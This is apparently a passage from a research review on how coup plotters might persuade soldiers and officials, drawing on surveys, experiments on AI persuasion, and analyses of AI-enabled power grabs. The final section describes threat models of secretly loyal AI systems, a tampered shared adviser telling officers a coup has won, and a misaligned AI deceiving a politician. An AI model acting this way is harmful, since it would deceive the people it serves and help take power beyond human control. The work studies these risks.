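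Between April and August 2019, 1,659 of the respondents also took part in an experiment. A control group read nothing. Four other groups, of about 330 people each, first read a different true statement. The statements were about the protesters' chant that the army and the people are brothers, an opposition platform calling for democratic control of the armed forces, Russia's support for the regime, and the United Nations' support for the protests. The intervals below are calculated from the estimates and standard errors in Grewal's appendix.

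| Reminder | Who read it | Change in share expecting restraint (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chant of brotherhood | Conscripts | +9 | −1 to +20 |
| Chant of brotherhood | Everyone else | −8 | −15 to 0 |
| Democratic control | Ordinary soldiers | +1 | −10 to +11 |
| Democratic control | Sergeants and officers | −11 | −19 to −3 |
| Russian support | All | −7 | −14 to +1 |
| UN support | All | −2 | −9 to +5 |

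Only the call for democratic control had an effect clearly different from zero. It also gave people the most new information, since just 20% had heard of the platform, while 99% knew the chant. Grewal attributes this effect to officers, who had privileges to lose, but more than two-thirds of the group it affected were non-commissioned officers. He also concludes that the reaction of the country supplying the arms matters and the UN's does not, but the 5-point gap between the two estimates could easily be due to chance.

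The chant's effect differed by 17 points between conscripts and everyone else (interval about 6 to 28), so the same words seem to have encouraged one group and put off the other. The reminder's effect was also about 14 points lower among active-duty personnel than among those who had left, and its estimated effect on active-duty personnel, who would have received the order, was negative.

Rank and origin were not clearly better than the reminders at predicting the answers. Senior officers were about 11 points more likely than sergeants to expect restraint, but there were so few of them that this could be chance. Native Arabic speakers were about 9 points more likely to expect it than speakers of other languages. Grewal did not measure military pay, and household income did not noticeably change how people reacted to the reminders. His model, including reminders, rank, language, province and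 political views, explained about 12% of the variation in the answers. The survey therefore gives little support to a strong version of either account.

One of his largest estimates is observational. Senior officers who saw the protests as wholly nonviolent were about 35 percentage points more likely to expect restraint. But around 85% of all respondents saw them that way, so the comparison probably includes only about ten senior officers who did not. Officers who already favoured a crackdown might also have been more likely to see violence.

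It is also uncertain how many of the self-described soldiers were really soldiers. When asked whether a sergeant outranks a corporal, 72% of them answered correctly, compared with 37% of civilians. Grewal reports a p-value of 0.02 for this difference. A p-value that high for so wide a gap implies that very few people in at least one group answered the question, so it is a weaker check on impostors than it looks.

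Grewal asked 72 retired senior Tunisian officers how they would respond to an order to fire on protesters. He reports in a summary for Good Authority that officers from the neglected interior, where many protests begin, were almost twice as likely to side with the protesters as officers from the coast. Officers dissatisfied with the army's political influence were also more supportive of defection. He describes no message or treatment, so the survey cannot show whether an argument would have changed either group's answers.

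The army's conduct in 2017 fitted these answers. President Essebsi publicly asked it to defend an oil site at Tataouine, and ten days later it let protesters shut the pump. Good Authority inferred that coastal elites would find it harder to bring back autocracy by force. But on 25 July 2021 President Kais Saied suspended parliament, and soldiers kept its speaker out of the building (Grewal 2021). Saied needed soldiers only to guard a gate, whereas the survey question was about shooting at a crowd. A retired colonel-major said the army had to carry out the president's orders "while remaining neutral". Another retired officer told Grewal that the military, like most Tunisians, had been uncomfortable with the chaos before the suspension.

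### Soldiers asked about the law

American officers say they strongly oppose using the army at home. Hanson and Knuppe (2024), in *Polarization versus professionalism*, surveyed 137 mid-career officers studying at the US Naval War College and about 800 voters. Everyone read one story in which a crowd surrounds Wisconsin's capitol to stop officials certifying a presidential election, and another in which protests in Pittsburgh turn violent after a policeman shoots someone. Hanson and Knuppe randomly described the protesters as Democrats or Republicans, then asked whether the president should send in soldiers with the governor's permission.

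Fewer than 25% of the officers agreed, compared with more than 65% of the voters. The protesters' party had no significant effect on the officers. But with 137 people in two groups, an effect would have to be about 15 points to be distinguishable from chance, so the experiment could have missed a partisan framing effect that changed the answers of one officer in ten.

Some officers wrote to the researchers to object that such deployments are always illegal under the Posse Comitatus Act, an 1878 law that limits the use of the army as police. They were mistaken, because the law has large exceptions and Hanson and Knuppe had written the stories to fit them. Hanson and Knuppe still think that officers' opposition rests on professional commitment rather than what they know. Veterans and soldiers' relatives, who should know more about the military than most people, supported deployment about as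 much as other voters, while longer-serving officers opposed it more than their juniors. This is reasonable evidence, but they did not test the explanation directly by telling a random half of the officers what the law allows. If some officers refuse because they misunderstand the law, a president's lawyer might change their minds by explaining it correctly.

Two more recent studies did vary something close to law. In June 2025, the Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts polled 818 active-duty service members. UMass Amherst (2025) reports that 80% understood their duty to uphold the constitution and humanitarian law even against orders. Among those first prompted to think about unlawful orders, 56% said they would obey an order to use nuclear weapons, compared with 69% of the others, according to Minnesota Lawyer (2025). Air Force Times' *4 in 5 US troops surveyed understand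 duty to disobey illegal orders* (2025) reports that a reminder of international law raised willingness to disobey by 8 points. The researchers call the results preliminary.

Most of these people already knew the duty, so the reminders probably worked by bringing it to mind. That fits the evidence from Seoul, where the legal officers who objected were applying law that their commanders could have looked up. A plotter might therefore have the opposite effect by keeping the conversation on the emergency and away from the law.

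*Military Personnel, Order Following, and Anti-Democratic Leadership* (Oberfield 2026) found in an experiment that US service members were divided over whether to obey a president who was subverting democracy. A pro-democracy message from a bipartisan Congress made them more willing to disobey unlawful orders, while a similar message from military leaders had no effect. The source of the message evidently mattered, but it is less clear why. Congress might have persuaded them that the orders were wrong. Or, since Congress can investigate and remove a president, they might have inferred from its message that he would lose and that those who refused him would be safe.

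The officers who answer such surveys may not be typical. About 20% of the Naval War College students responded. Just Security's *What Do Future U.S. Generals Think About Dissent, Disobedience, and Resignation?* describes another survey of 221 senior officers, 18.4% of the students at three war colleges. Most respondents thought that officers should use moral discretion when necessary. Officers who believe in obeying without discussion may be less likely to answer a survey about disobedience.

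### Mayors, legislators and officials

Researchers have been able to test whether information changes the decisions of civilians in office. *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), by Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira and colleagues, reports two experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In the first, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and they changed their estimates after seeing them. They gave more weight to larger studies. In the second, the researchers told some mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters, from a base of about a third.

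This is among the clearest evidence that information alone can change what people in power do, because the mayors' posts and budgets stayed the same. But the letters were cheap, raised revenue and threatened nobody the mayors depended on, so the mayors were learning a better way to get something they already wanted. An officer who hears that a takeover is illegal, however, has to give something up to act on that information.

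Officials often don't act on evidence, even when it is useful and inexpensive. Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos examined 73 trials that 30 American cities had run on their own letters and messages to residents. The cities later adopted the tested version in 27% of cases, and the strength of the evidence did little to predict which ones. Cities were much more likely to adopt it if they had already been sending that kind of communication. The officials had helped produce the evidence, so ignorance of it can hardly explain why they failed to use it.

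In experiments at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops, Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville found that policymakers gave more weight to better-than-expected results than to worse-than-expected ones. They also paid too little attention to how uncertain the results were. If plotters' contacts reason this way, an encouraging report will influence them more than a discouraging one of equal quality.

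Long arguments can fail to persuade people who have already taken a side. Martin Baekgaard and colleagues asked 954 Danish local politicians to interpret data comparing public and private providers. The politicians tended to misread figures that contradicted their existing views. They relied on those views even more when given more evidence, although the researchers had expected it to correct the misreading. A minister who dislikes a president's plan may become harder to persuade as the president's envoy adds arguments.

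Field experiments on lobbying have produced mixed results. In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed New Mexico voters about a proposed tax rebate and sent the local results to a random half of the state's House members. Those who received them were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole found that calls from constituents made Michigan legislators about 12 points more likely to support an anti-bullying bill. Matthew Camp, Michael Schwam-Baird and Adam Zelizer randomised direct lobbying in four experiments in two state legislatures and found no effect.

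The two successful campaigns gave legislators information about the voters who could remove them. This was persuasion rather than inducement, but it worked through the legislators' interest in re-election. In the four null experiments, the lobbyists mostly offered arguments for a bill. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove that this difference explains the results, though politicians may well listen more closely to news about their own prospects.

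### Whether elites respond differently

Most experiments on persuasion use members of the public, so it matters whether elites respond to messages in the same way. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Joshua Kertzer compared the effects of 162 treatments from experiments that researchers had run on both elite and public samples. The two groups usually responded in similar ways, and Kertzer concluded that political scientists exaggerate the differences. Where the groups' attitudes differed, he attributed much of the gap to elites being more often male, older and better educated, rather than to their experience.

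The officers at the Naval War College complicate the second finding. Most of them were college-educated men, a group that in the public sample was more favourable to sending in soldiers than other voters were. The make-up of the officer sample should therefore have narrowed the gap between officers and public, but the gap was still more than 40 points. Something about being an officer, or about who becomes and remains one, made a very large difference to the starting opinion, but the protesters' party made little difference to either group. A plotter needs to know both his gatekeepers' starting opinion and how they respond to a message, because two groups can respond similarly and still end up far apart.

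Kertzer's result also partly reflects how hard it is to detect differences with small elite samples. A comparison of 137 officers with 800 voters can miss a fairly large gap. Lior Sheffer, Peter Loewen and colleagues tested politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel, and found that their choices about risk depended more than citizens' choices did on whether the question described the outcomes as gains or losses. The politicians were also more inclined to persist with a policy after money had been spent on it. Experience in office evidently does not protect people from being swayed by framing that supplies no new facts.

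All these comparisons put elites and the public in the same hypothetical situation. They suggest that a colonel reasons like other people, but they don't show how he would reason with a unit under his command and a superior on the telephone, a situation other people never face.

### Beliefs about colleagues and about who will win

Researchers have tested elites' beliefs about policy facts more thoroughly than their other beliefs, and the evidence includes real decisions. The only evidence on beliefs about legality comes from soldiers' answers to questionnaires. Beliefs about colleagues and the chances of success matter most in the formal models, but these are the beliefs for which there is the least evidence on gatekeepers.

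The best military evidence on peer influence comes from Norwegian recruits. *Is support for authoritarian rule contagious?* (Dahlum, Hanson and colleagues, 2025) used the army's random assignment of recruits to rooms. According to PsyPost's *Anti-democratic attitudes are highly contagious, new psychology study finds*, more than 1,300 recruits answered questions before they met their roommates, then lived with them for eight weeks. Many moved towards their roommates' level of support for authoritarian rule. In a separate experiment, telling soldiers how much others supported authoritarian rule changed their own support.

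The recruits gave these answers privately, so fear of standing out is unlikely to explain the change. They seem to have adopted some of their peers' views. This goes further than Ermakoff's alignment, in which a deputy can keep his opinion and still vote with the group. But the recruits were young, new to the army and had eight weeks to change, so officers who have served for twenty years might change much less in one night.

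People may also change their beliefs without changing their conduct. In another experiment in the Norwegian army, described by FREE Network, Folke and colleagues told recruits what their peers considered sexual harassment and how well women performed on military tests. This lastingly improved the recruits' knowledge, but reported harassment fell by too little to distinguish from chance.

Adam Zelizer arranged for randomly chosen members of a state legislature to receive briefings on particular bills. Unbriefed members who shared offices with them also became more likely to co-sponsor the bills. Persuading one legislator could therefore win over others, but co-sponsoring a minor bill carries almost no risk, so the same may not hold for defection.

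None of these studies changed what an officer or minister expected his colleagues to do in a crisis. The nearest test was an experiment with university students in Hong Kong. Before a pro-democracy march in 2016, Davide Cantoni, David Yang and colleagues told a random group of students what other students planned to do. Those who came to expect a larger turnout became less likely to march. Unlike the officers in most of the formal models, the students seem to have reasoned that a big march could succeed without them. A single brigade commander can't assume that he is dispensable, so he might react the opposite way, but nobody has tested this.

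There is a similar gap in the evidence on how a takeover's chance of success affects officers' choices. Algerian soldiers who read about Russia's support may have thought the regime more secure, but Grewal did not measure that belief separately. To estimate a joining threshold, a researcher would have to give officers different odds of success for the same plot and find the odds at which their answers changed. A first attempt could use a hypothetical plot, though few armies would welcome such a study.

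### When a wrong guess can mean prison

People are poor judges of whether they would disobey. Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange asked one group of students what they would do if an experimenter wanted help recruiting others to a harmful study. Under 4% said they would comply. When the researchers put a different group in that situation, 77% complied. Neither group faced any serious penalty for refusing. Charli Carpenter, who directs the Human Security Lab, has the same reservation about her own poll. In UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*, she says that whether troops would actually disobey is "a murkier question".

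When officers face penalties for being on the losing side, their beliefs about who will win also matter. Suppose an officer receives an order to help close a parliament, and refusing is worth 2 units of self-respect to him. In an anonymous survey he has nothing else at stake, so he says he would refuse. In an actual takeover, everyone on the losing side will lose 10 units. If p is the chance that the takeover succeeds, refusing is worth 2 − 10p to him and obeying is worth −10(1 − p). He will refuse only if he thinks p is below 60%.

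If the losers instead lose 100 units, the cutoff falls to 51%. If a legal adviser raised the value of his self-respect from 2 to 4, the cutoff would rise from 60% to 70% in the first case, but only from 51% to 52% in the second. As the penalties grow, appeals to law and conscience matter less, unless they also change his view of who will win. Surveys therefore probably overstate the effect of a legal reminder and miss most of the effect of news about the takeover's progress.

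High stakes also make that news more valuable. If the officer thinks the chances are even, knowing the winner would be worth 4 units to him with a penalty of 10 and 49 units with a penalty of 100, so the higher penalty gives him much more reason to telephone other commanders and watch what their units do. Because officers watch one another in this way, Gallopin warns in the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *In Practice* against treating defections mainly as symptoms of old grievances. But an officer who badly wants information will also check it if he can, so he may make several telephone calls before he believes a lie.

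This reasoning assumes that both sides would punish equally. Suppose instead that the plotters would take 100 units from an officer who refused, while one who obeyed a failed takeover would lose only 10 because he could plead that he had followed orders. He would then refuse only if he gave the takeover less than about a 9% chance of success, so most news would leave him obedient. High stakes make interests matter more when the penalties are lopsided, and expectations matter more when the penalties are balanced. Some officers in Seoul may not have known which situation they were in, since they could only guess how a court would treat obedience.

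The calculation also assumes that people reason well under pressure. Benjamin Enke, Uri Gneezy and colleagues gave students in Nairobi problems that people often get wrong, and offered some students bonuses worth more than a month's income. Those offered the large bonuses took about 40% longer but did little or no better. If officers are similar, high stakes would make them more attentive but not much harder to mislead. Officers deciding at midnight may also lack the extra time that the students took.

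Opinions can shift during a real emergency, at least among people who are watching it. The Human Security Lab happened to be surveying Americans with military training during a crisis over Iran. Support for leaving nuclear decisions to the president alone dropped by 10 points as the bombing went on, according to UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans' Support of President's Sole Authority*. The survey did not randomise exposure to the news, and none of these people had to decide whether to carry out an order. Grewal notes that the effects of short reminders like his fade within days or even hours. That would seriously limit their use in an election campaign, but an officer in Seoul had to hold to his decision only until the Assembly voted.

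## Experiments on AI persuasion, and whether they carry over to elites

Conversational AI has beaten some very skilled human persuaders, though so far only in writing and only with members of the public. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. They published their analysis plans before collecting data. The preprint appeared in June 2026, and the latest version adds a follow-up from September. In the first three experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or an AI model trying to change their minds, and rated it again. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The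 table shows how much further each kind of human persuader moved participants' ratings than that chat did.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

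All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the issues, averaged eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Then 43 of them received coaching, in which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about 1 point, which could have been chance. (The table compares the coached debaters with the AI in their own experiment. By that measure, the AI led by 6.0 points before coaching.) Of the 275 people in the first two experiments, the best trailed the AI by about 4 points.

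The AI's average shift of about 13 points is a different measure from the share of people who changed sides. Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the kind of persuader.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 professional canvassers from a company that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 21p more than the control group, and those who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more. The donations were real money, but being persuaded could cost a participant at most £1.

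### Why the AI won

The debaters averaged 54 words per message and took 95 seconds over each, while the AI averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (estimated difference 0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to +1.6).

They think the AI usually won because it made more factual claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when unrestricted and about 12 when restricted. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. But the restriction changed speed, length and the number of claims together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The reported figures also imply that the coached debaters made fewer than five claims per conversation, yet they tied an AI that made about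 12, so the number of claims probably isn't the whole explanation.

Typing may have put the humans at a disadvantage. At an ordinary speaking pace of about 150 words a minute, a debater could deliver nearly 240 words in 95 seconds. An AI speaking aloud can go no faster than its listener can follow, so it might lose much of its advantage on the telephone, which the commanders in Seoul relied on during the martial law operation. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) found that an AI could shift people's stated beliefs in spoken conversation, but their spoken test had only 24 participants and no human persuader for comparison.

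An earlier and larger set of experiments gives firmer evidence that information matters. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults. Models told to use facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. The researchers assigned these instructions at random, so differences between the participants are unlikely to explain the gap. Larger models were also more persuasive, but only by an estimated 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them.

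Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. In one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions. One method of training open models to persuade made them 2.3 points more persuasive and reduced their share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination they examined would move people by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

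When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive, so false claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people. The later experiments suggest that listeners rarely notice when claims are false. Participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

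### Changing minds and prompting action

An officer can agree with an argument without changing what he does. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured both opinion and action among 14,779 British adults. Conversations with an AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 conditions, but with so few conditions the true figure could be from about −0.5 to 0.5.

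In the petition experiments, AI persuasion affected opinions mainly among people who did not already support the cause, and affected signing mainly among people who did. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis, so it is less certain than the main results. If it holds for officers, it would be easier for an AI to get a doubtful officer to act on his doubts than to make a loyal one disloyal. General Yeo in Seoul already opposed martial law, so an appeal to act on that opinion might have been more likely to work than another argument against the plan.

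### Tailoring the message to the person

"Targeted" persuasion can mean choosing whom to address or adapting the message to the person addressed. Experiments on AI persuasion have mainly tested the second, often using fairly limited information about the person, such as age, party and personality scores.

Several experiments found little benefit from personalizing messages. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 details about each reader, but its messages were not measurably more persuasive than generic ones. In the 2025 experiments, personal information added 0.43 points on average (interval 0.22 to 0.64). No method of using it added more than 1 point, even though some models were given participants' own explanations of their views.

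Other studies found a larger effect from personalization. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, reported that messages matched to people's psychological profiles had significantly more influence, in studies with 1,788 participants in total. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found in three studies that people judged political adverts more persuasive when the adverts suited their personality.

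One result in favour of tailoring has since weakened. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) ran debates with 900 people. When GPT-4 knew its opponent's age, party and other details, the odds that the opponent would move towards its side were 81% higher than in debates between two humans. GPT-4 also reportedly did significantly better with these details than without them. Their *Author Correction* (September 2026) reported an error in this second comparison. The details raised the odds by an estimated 49%, but the interval runs from −3% to +128%, so tailoring may have had no effect in these debates or may have more than doubled the odds.

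Differences in design explain at least part of the disagreement. Carrella and colleagues asked people how persuasive they found an advert, but people can like an advert that suits them without changing their minds. They also recruited only people with unusually high or low scores for openness to experience, and compared adverts that suited them with adverts that didn't. That comparison can exaggerate the benefit of tailoring, because a badly matched message may persuade less than a generic one. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), which tested appeals for donations, wrongly tailored messages did worse than generic ones in both studies, while correctly tailored messages did better in only one.

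Personal details probably help even less in a conversation. An AI that knows nothing about a person beforehand can still respond to each objection he raises, so a "generic" conversation is already partly tailored to him.

These results do not rule out larger gains from better information. Hackenburg and Margetts wrote in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that they expected other experiments to find an advantage where theirs had not. An officer's age and openness score probably matter less to his choice than his patron, his grievances and his fear of prosecution. No experiment described here gave an AI that kind of information about someone facing a comparable decision.

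### How long the effect lasts

Most of the effect fades within months. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. For the September 2026 follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

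The researchers did not preregister the follow-up, but its result makes it less likely that participants had only said what the researchers wanted to hear. It also suggests that one conversation would do little to keep an official's support through a slow takeover, though it might do more in one that took a single night.

### Knowing the motive and hearing the other side

Disclosing a chatbot's purpose can make it much less persuasive, while labelling it as an AI makes little difference. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. It moved people by 12.6 points when they saw no notice, though nearly all of them realised it was an AI, and by 13.1 when a label told them so. When a notice also disclosed the chatbot's purpose and quoted its instructions, the shift fell to 6.3 points.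 Those instructions included an order to conceal the purpose, so participants may have reacted to the concealment as well.

A more general warning had a similar effect. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, warned some of their 3,208 American participants that developers or users can instruct AI models to persuade, and that such models may present one side of an issue. Warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48% (interval 37% to 60%). Adding to the warning which side the model would take made no detectable difference. The study has not yet been peer reviewed.

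Carrella and colleagues, by contrast, found that warnings had no meaningful effect on how persuasive their adverts were. Their pop-ups told people that an advert's style seemed designed to appeal to them. But people already know that a political advert is trying to persuade them, whereas they may take a chatbot for a neutral source of facts.

Insiders in a crisis will often hear from both sides, but no published experiment seems to have had people hear rival AI persuaders on the same question before deciding. If opposing effects simply cancelled, someone who heard an AI on one side and an elite debater on the other would end up about 4.6 points closer to the AI's position. But people may not combine arguments this way. In the debates that Salvi and colleagues ran, each participant argued one side against an opponent. Participants tended to end up more convinced of the side they had argued,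 except when they faced GPT-4 with access to personal details about them. Arguing for a position may therefore protect people from the opposing case, though the researchers had assigned these participants their positions.

### Whether the results apply to a general, minister or judge

No published experiment appears to have tested AI persuasion on generals, ministers or judges, or on officials deciding whether to go along with a seizure of power. Kertzer found that elites and the public usually respond similarly in surveys, but officials in a crisis differ in several ways from the participants in these AI experiments.

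Even among ordinary participants, responses varied widely. When Moore and colleagues sorted 84 conversations by how people's beliefs changed, about half of the participants had barely changed their views. The rest changed a lot at first, then partly drifted back. The sorting method would have produced separate groups even without a natural gap between them, but a large average change can still include many people whom the AI hardly affected.

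Expertise should make officials harder to persuade about their own field. In the experiments with expert persuaders, the AI's lead over humans was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. The difference is small, and these figures don't measure the AI's total effect. None of these participants had a judge's knowledge of the law. Expertise would also help officials less in resisting persuasion about recent events, since a general who knows military law may still not know which units have moved.

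An official's advisers can check claims and supply counterarguments, which should weaken a persuader who relies on many claims of uneven accuracy. Advisers would help less if the official had only a few minutes to decide, or if the advisers had relied on the same AI. These experiments did not give participants an adviser, so it is unknown how much advisers would protect an official.

Officials also expect people to lobby them, and the warning experiments suggest that suspicion could roughly halve an AI's effect. But researchers truthfully warned the participants in those experiments, whereas an officer has to guess who is deceiving him. If he distrusts every message, he may also dismiss a correct report that his orders are illegal, which could help a plotter who needs officers to keep obeying.

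Access is a larger obstacle for an outsider. The researchers paid people to talk to the AI, whereas a general can ignore it. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest in the petition study that getting people to engage may be the main limit on AI persuasion. The human persuaders in their later experiments were also strangers to the participants, while a minister may hear from a colleague he has trusted for twenty years. An AI system that a ministry already used for briefings would have much better access than an outsider, and perhaps more trust. None of the studies here tested whether officials would listen to such a system, or how much it could persuade them.

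Higher personal stakes probably make persuasion harder, at least when it relies on opinions about policy. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) summarises decades of research in which beliefs tied to identity or morals proved far more resistant to persuasion than low-stakes ones. Moore and colleagues came closer to personal stakes by asking people about their own real decisions, such as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one. In 106 conversations, the AI shifted their stated views significantly more than a control conversation did. But the researchers measured what people believed, not whether they resigned, and resigning is much safer than disobeying a commander during a coup.

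Repeated conversations could make an AI's influence on someone stronger or weaker. If a monthly conversation always moved someone by 10 points, and 40% of the accumulated effect survived until the next one, the total would level off at about 17 points. In practice, later conversations might have less effect, and the person might come to trust the AI more, or catch it in a false claim and stop believing it. According to *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), most existing studies used simplified, one-off situations. Participants in the first three expert-persuader experiments could return for several sessions, but within each experiment they discussed a different issue every time.

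Finally, an officer's choice depends on what his colleagues will do. Sasaki (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, tested a related effect by adding a second AI agent to a conversation as a fellow listener. People changed their opinions more when this agent accepted the argument and less when it resisted. But nobody in the experiment faced a penalty for ending up on the losing side, so it measured conformity of opinion, not behavior in a coordination game.

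A private conversation also doesn't show an officer that his colleagues have heard the same message, as a broadcast does. An AI might therefore convince him that a takeover is justified, or that he should refuse to support it, and he might still be unwilling to act first. No experiment appears to have tested whether an AI can change what someone expects his colleagues to do when his own safety depends on predicting them correctly.

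## Analyses of AI-enabled power grabs: when persuading insiders would matter

A plotter who cannot persuade his gatekeepers may try to do without them. This is the main concern of *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Its premise is that even dictators need soldiers to use force, civil servants to carry out policy, and a large workforce to keep the economy running. Any of these people can refuse, and the report treats their reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders as a crucial historical check on power that sufficiently advanced AI could remove.

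The argument concerns AI far more capable than anything that existed in April 2025, including systems that could control robots in place of soldiers. Such AI could help someone seize power in three ways. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with systems that openly obey him alone. Someone inside an AI company could build systems that seem to serve their users but are secretly loyal to him. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to AI that is much better at weapons design, hacking, strategy and persuasion than anyone else's.

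Persuasion is therefore only one capability among several, and it gets little space. Forethought lists military, cyber and strategic capabilities as the most relevant to a coup, and says it is unclear how far AI will surpass people at persuasion and strategy. In its main example of AI persuasion, a president's party wins landslide elections with expertly targeted messages, so the people persuaded are voters rather than generals or ministers.

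One mechanism in the report does concern what gatekeepers believe. Like Singh, Forethought thinks that coups often succeed by making success seem inevitable. If most officers relied on the same AI adviser, whoever controlled it could have every copy tell them at once that the coup had already won. Even a private message could work like a public broadcast if an officer knew that his colleagues all consulted the adviser and he expected it to tell them the same thing. The message would lose this effect if he suspected that someone had tampered with the adviser.

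### Whether replacing people would be enough

In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson compared these routes more explicitly. He thought that loyal AI deployed throughout the military and government could be enough by itself, but that it was "a lot less clear" whether exclusive access to superior AI would be. The most obvious use of such access would be to work out how to get loyal systems deployed, so on his account persuasion and strategy would mainly help a plotter reach the point where he no longer needed anyone's consent. Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, but called the number "very made up". This estimate covers every route, not just persuasion.

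Davidson also thought that a plotter would not have to replace everyone, and could win if a tenth of an automated force obeyed him while the rest did nothing in the confusion. A leader who depends on a broad coalition has to offer his supporters an ideology they can accept, which limits how openly he can grab power. A plotter who replaced those supporters with AI systems that follow his instructions would not need one. *Extreme power concentration*, a research profile by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, similarly puts automation first among its reasons for concern.

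But a plotter would usually need people's cooperation to replace them with machines. In Forethought's scenarios, managers at an AI company overrule engineers who want ethical constraints, military officials buy robots without settling whether the robots should put the law or the head of state first, and judges let a president automate his administration. Some of these gatekeepers may not realise what they are making possible. An official who approves a purchasing contract risks much less than a colonel in a coup, so the official's decision looks more like the policy questions on which AI has measurably changed people's opinions. But the official would have more time to take advice, and the effect of one conversation might fade before he signed. Even if loyal machines are the greater danger, persuasion could matter a good deal in the years before anyone deploys them.

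### Writers who give persuasion a larger part

Kastner wrote a fictional scenario in which the head of an AI company gains political power with the help of a superintelligent AI. An earlier draft contained a military coup, but Kastner replaced it with a gradual rise through persuasion, reasoning that an AI able to defeat the human military with robots could probably manage something less heavy-handed. Kastner tentatively thinks the AI could have a good chance even if it were no better at politics than the best human politicians, as long as it also knew what every important person wanted and could influence them all in a coordinated way. This advantage comes largely from information and coordination, which the persuasion experiments did not test. The company head also benefits from being powerful to begin with.

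*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues against picturing a persuasive AI as a salesman. In its central example, a busy politician has an AI adviser that has often been right when he was wrong. The AI now tells him, falsely, that a long-serving human adviser is undermining him. His chief of staff, a think-tank report and a stream of emails from constituents all seem to confirm this, though much of that evidence also comes from the AI. The politician doesn't resist the lie, because he can't tell it apart from the good advice he gets every day. The essay is mainly about AI that pursues its own aims, but it allows that someone could have given the AI a secret loyalty, which a plotter could exploit.

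The essay has a serious answer to the objection that a general can simply ignore an AI that tries to persuade him. Governments are already installing AI systems. The essay notes that in January 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the chatbot Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. It also argues that officials who distrust a very capable AI adviser will work more slowly and lose ground to those who trust it.

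However, the essay supports its claim with an imagined case, and it claims only that AI could get most people to accept something slightly outside what they would normally consider, such as a false charge against a colleague. An order to close parliament is much further outside that range, and an official who received one would have unusually strong reasons to check it. The trusted AI adviser would probably be more dangerous months before the order, when it could separate the official from the people he would have checked with.

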